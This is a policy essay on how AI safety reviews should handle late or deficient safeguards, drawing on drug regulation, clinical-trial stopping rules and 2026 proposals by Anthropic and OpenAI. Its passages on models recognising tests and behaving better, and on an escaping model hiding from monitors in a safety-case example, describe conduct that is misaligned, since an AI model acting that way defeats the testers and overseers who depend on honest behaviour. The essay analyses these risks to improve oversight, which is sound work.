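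The rule for what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline is easy to overlook. Under a 1938 US law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for thalidomide in 1960, kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Thalidomide was later found to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a new drug now stays off the market until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline.

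### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to review their safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the same of developers who choose to sign it.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine review | At least once a year | At least every twelve months |
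| Earlier review | When the developer thinks it appropriate | When the developer has grounds to believe that its framework, or its adherence to it, has materially weakened |
| After a change | New text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | A changelog, and the new text to the AI Office within five business days |
| Who reviews and decides | The developer | The developer |
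| If the review is late | The state can seek a fine | The Commission can investigate and fine |

Neither text imposes a hold when a review is late. The Commission can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act, but it has to decide to use that power.

The developer is also the first to judge whether a change is big enough to need explaining. SB 53 applies its 30-day rule to a "material modification" but, as Zhu points out, does not define the term. Neither text requires the list of changes that Zhu recommends. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, uses wording very close to SB 53's to promise a changelog with justifications. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal, so readers cannot check the changes it describes.

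Those four versions appeared in about eight months, so the yearly minimum hardly constrains a company that revises this often. A yearly review is reasonable for rules about who signs off a release or how staff report concerns, but it is too infrequent for the safeguards themselves. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews. A regulator who wants a review by the time it doubles needs one every four months, and one who wants a review by the time it grows 50 percent needs one every $4 \log_2 1.5 \approx 2.3$ months.

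SB 53 and the EU code both include more frequent checks alongside the yearly one. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the EU code, developers generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. These checks come closer to matching the pace of the technology, but developers still do the assessments themselves.

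### Passing by luck

More frequent review gives a bad safeguard more chances to pass. Suppose a deficient safeguard passes any one test 10 percent of the time, and the developer may go ahead after a single pass. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one pass in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^{n}$$

| Tests | Chance that the deficient safeguard passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
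| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

To keep the overall risk at 10 percent across five attempts, each test would have to be strict enough that the safeguard passes only about 2 percent of the time.

Another remedy is to count every result. If a safeguard must pass at least four of five tests, the deficient one will succeed less than once in 2,000 attempts. A good safeguard that passes any one test 95 percent of the time will meet this rule about 98 percent of the time. Repeated testing helps under this rule because failures count as well as passes. The rule must be set before the first test, or a developer with one pass and four failures could still call the pass decisive.

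Real tests are rarely independent. If a developer repeats the same questions and the model gives the same answers, the fifth test adds no information and the risk stays at 10 percent. If engineers patch the safeguard after each failure, a later pass may reflect a real improvement or only a good fit to those questions. Reviewers can tell the difference by holding back some questions for the final test.

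### What clinical trials do

Medical researchers have the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends. If a drug does nothing, researchers who analyze the results once at the usual threshold will wrongly find an effect 5 percent of the time. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop at the first apparent success, the error rate rises to about 14 percent. This is lower than the 23 percent for five independent tests because each look includes the patients from earlier ones.

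Statisticians deal with this by setting stopping limits before the trial starts. The table gives two standard sets of limits for a trial with five looks at the data. Each limit is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the drug did nothing. The trial's p-value has to fall below the limit for the trial to stop.

| Look | Same limit each time (Pocock) | Strict at first (O'Brien-Fleming) |
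|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Both keep the overall error rate at 5 percent. The second makes it very hard to declare success early and leaves the final threshold almost unchanged, so it suits people who distrust early positive results.

An independent data monitoring board, typically made up of doctors and a statistician, usually reviews the interim results, which the company and the treating doctors do not see. The board recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of hormone treatment after the menopause, the board used limits that were easier to cross for harm than for benefit. In May 2002 it recommended ending the part that combined oestrogen and progestin about three years early, because breast cancers had crossed their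 limit and the overall harm outweighed the benefit.

AI developers could copy much of this. They could write down the pass mark and the number of attempts before testing, give an outside board the results before management sees them, and require less evidence to stop a model than to release it.

Reviewing AI safeguards differs from reviewing a drug trial in some important ways. A trial gives the same drug throughout, so its evidence accumulates, whereas results from testing March's model may be of little use in judging June's. Doctors can compare the number of strokes and cancers in treated and untreated groups, but AI reviewers have to rely on indirect signs because they can't wait for enough catastrophes to compare. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better. If it recognises more of its tests, the chance of a lucky pass on a single test might rise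 from 10 to 20 percent, which would raise the chance of at least one lucky pass in five tests from 41 to 67 percent.

Even the board that monitors a clinical trial normally only makes recommendations. Companies tend to follow them because ethics committees and regulators would ask why they hadn't, but an AI developer has much less to fear from ignoring a reviewer.

### The proposals of 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published the most detailed proposals. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain computing threshold for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of them. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had widened this to five principles for legislation.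 According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to assess risks when they started training a frontier model, when they started using it internally and when they released it, and regulators could block any of these stages.

Earlier review makes sense because the incidents that summer came from models still in training or testing. But letting the government block a model is a weaker safeguard than requiring developers to get permission first. Amodei compares his plan with aviation, where a new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator certifies it. In the outline in his June essay, he gives the government the power to stop a dangerous model but doesn't say whether a developer may go ahead if the testers are late.

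The table compares his more specific proposals with those from OpenAI and the industry.

| Proposal | What starts the check | Who decides | If the safeguard is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | They are present all the time | The company, or a regulator if a law gives it the power | The evaluators report it, but work can continue |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | The wait still ends after 14 days |
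| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | A frontier model with much greater capabilities | The company, unless an agency steps in | The agency can extend the wait |
| Common limits on capability | A model approaches an agreed level | Not specified | Developers stay below the limit |
| OpenAI's safety documentation | A planned training run | Three senior people at OpenAI | They can refuse or pause the run |
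| Industry standards body | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. His first step was to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

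This would solve part of the evidence problem. An outsider who tests a finished model sees one result, while an evaluator inside the company could also see the failed attempts before it. The evaluator could also check whether a safeguard due in December had any staff working on it in September.

An evaluator who finds a shortfall can report it but cannot delay the model. The main objection is therefore that companies can let evaluators in and ignore them, or show them less than promised, as companies seem to have done so far to protect their intellectual property. Amodei responds by proposing to make the arrangement a legal duty. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* reports that the evaluators could work for the government or for government-licensed private organisations, with bank supervision as a model.

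Bank supervisors have legal powers that AI evaluators lack, but even they can be too slow. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. An AI law could avoid some of this delay by setting a deadline for resolving each serious finding and requiring a hold if the deadline is missed.

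Another difficulty is that evaluators may go easy on a company that pays them or might hire them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* promises a proposal by 15 December on who should fund evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Those are the right questions, but Anthropic has not asked what evaluators should have the authority to stop.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

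Amodei also wants to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. Companies have done the mundane parts of this for years, such as having a model write code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor would build the next one. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it.

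Dario Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period, in passages reproduced in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment, for each model that advances the frontier.

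The legal version of the wait exempts safety work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports a similar exemption in Anthropic's own wait, during which models the company has found safe for internal use may do security and safety research. The exemption is sensible, but someone needs to police it, because a better way of training models to follow instructions, for example, may make them both safer and more capable.

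Critics mostly say that the wait is too short to matter. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models will come before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. On those assumptions, six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) makes a more careful estimate, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. It estimates that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days and 60-day waits by 126. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

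They explain that researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If research with the old model goes at 80 percent of its speed with the new one, a 60-day wait delays progress by 12 days, and ten such waits delay it by 120. The exact results depend on a speculative forecast, but the mechanism is convincing.

One defence of the wait is that it gives people time to examine a model before they rely on it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says that even a short delay stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Time for examination is a better defence than the delay itself, and it can be checked against how long tests take. Two weeks is enough for quick, automated checks such as Anthropic's red-teaming system, while 60 to 90 days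 would allow some slower checks by people, such as its bug bounties.

Anthropic's wait ends on the fifteenth day even if the tests are unfinished or have gone badly, although the company could still hold the model back. Under the proposed law, an agency could extend the wait, but as Amodei describes it, the agency would have to act in time. The American drug law of 1938 was similar, with nearly the same number of days. It would be safer not to use the model in research on its successors until the reviewers had approved it, and to let the developer ask a court to order a decision if they took too long.

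Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait alone. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic usually answers that a careful developer who falls behind leaves the decisions to careless ones. But that answer is less persuasive here than for a full pause because, on Gould and Bostock's own account, a developer loses little progress by waiting.

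### Shared limits on capability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on levels of capability that none of them will pass until they can monitor their models better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he proposed to measure those levels partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. If a model gave probability $p_i$ to each token that actually came next in a text of $N$ tokens, its log-perplexity is

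$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A lower value means better predictions. The table gives OpenAI's figures on its main test text. The middle column is $e^{-L}$, the geometric average of the probabilities, assuming natural logarithms. The value of 0.76 comes from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What appeared |
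|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further major capabilities in the last range but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become more aware of tests and current methods of checking their alignment to work less well. Many developers now monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. He gives a successor to this method as an example of a milestone.

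Under Pachocki's proposal, developers stay below the limit if the new monitoring is late. It is the only proposal in the earlier table that makes a hold the normal consequence of a late safeguard. It could also work before the danger exists, because engineers track the measure it limits throughout pretraining and could stop a run as it approached the limit. Most capability tests can't be run until a model works well enough to test.

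But developers have nothing to comply with yet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. The proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A developer that had reached the limit would have a strong incentive to declare its new monitor good enough, so the milestone needs a test with a fixed number of attempts, judged by someone other than the developer.

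The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, if two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, a model that splits it into 120 tokens scores 1.00, while one that splits it into 160 scores 0.75. That gap is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved the mathematical problems. Dividing the total loss by words or characters instead would fix this, since both models would score 1.2 per word.

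Companies also test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. Pachocki replies that greater openness would help them find a fair comparison. An outside body could probably provide one by running every model on the same private text, if it could be sure that no model had been trained on it.

A more serious objection is that perplexity misses progress after pretraining. Pachocki concedes, in a list of weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity. A developer could stay within the limit and keep adding capabilities through reinforcement learning. Pachocki thinks later training mostly brings out abilities that pretraining created, and he wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The other measurements seem essential. Perplexity may still be a better basis for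 limits than computing power, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing power. A METR employee makes this point in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), while doubting that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

Under Amodei's fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and could block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Business Standard that nobody can enforce such a block until the measures exist. He is right about the thresholds, but in the meantime a law could require testing, incident reports and evaluators, and could set a cautious provisional limit until the agency had a better one.

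### Safety cases before training

OpenAI hopes eventually to make a safety case before each training run. The case would begin with a claim, perhaps that the run will not harm anyone outside the company, and divide it into parts that evidence can support: that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors will detect it if it does, and that staff can stop it in time.

The strength of the argument depends on how those parts are linked. Suppose a model escapes in one run in 100 and the monitors miss one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in only one run in 1,000. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding from the monitors, and then the true figure could be close to one in 100. A reviewer should spend most of the time checking whether the failures are independent.

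Any of the three senior people who approve runs at OpenAI can presumably refuse if the evidence isn't ready. But a full safety case is still only an aspiration, so they can also approve a run with an incomplete one. OpenAI's guidelines include an exercise in which staff imagine that the run has failed and work out why, which should help if the approvers take the findings seriously.

The main objection is that nobody can make a rigorous case for a model whose abilities are unknown. Pachocki's own post supports this, since he can't say what will appear in the next range of perplexity. One reply is that the case can rest on containment, which requires an upper limit on how good the model will be at escaping but not a forecast of every new skill. The developer should therefore renew the case at set points during the run and stop if the model passes that limit.

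Another reply comes from Karnofsky (2024), who argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that mature risk management could easily take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments early and keep improving them. In his view, critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually settles the open questions. This is a good argument for publishing an imperfect safety case but a weaker one for relying on it, because correcting the document later can't always undo what an escaped model has done. OpenAI could follow Karnofsky's advice on smaller runs and require a stronger case for its largest.

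Pachocki's November post adds that developers should agree on how to test each other's safety cases for flaws, or at least on common rules for doing so, by the time the next models are in use. Outside testers would be a real improvement on three internal signatures, but they would need to see a good deal of confidential material. The promise of employee-like access has run into difficulty over confidentiality.

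### An industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could settle several of the open questions above, such as which text to use for measuring perplexity, how many attempts a safeguard gets and what a safety case must contain. It is not yet clear whether the body could do anything about a member whose safeguard is late.

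The obvious objection is that the companies would write their own rules, and might do so to suit themselves or to burden smaller rivals. Competitors who agree to slow down together may also break competition law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

Industry bodies can have real power if a government backs them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation supervised by a federal agency, can fine American brokerage firms and expel them. Expulsion matters because a broker generally can't deal with the public without being a member. An AI company could leave a voluntary body and carry on as before, so the new authority would need a law requiring membership, or perhaps large customers who insist on it.

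The body might also be late with its own standards, as the European ones were. Its founders could agree in advance that each member's strictest published safeguards stay in force until the common standard is ready. Otherwise a delay would benefit whichever member had the weakest safeguards.
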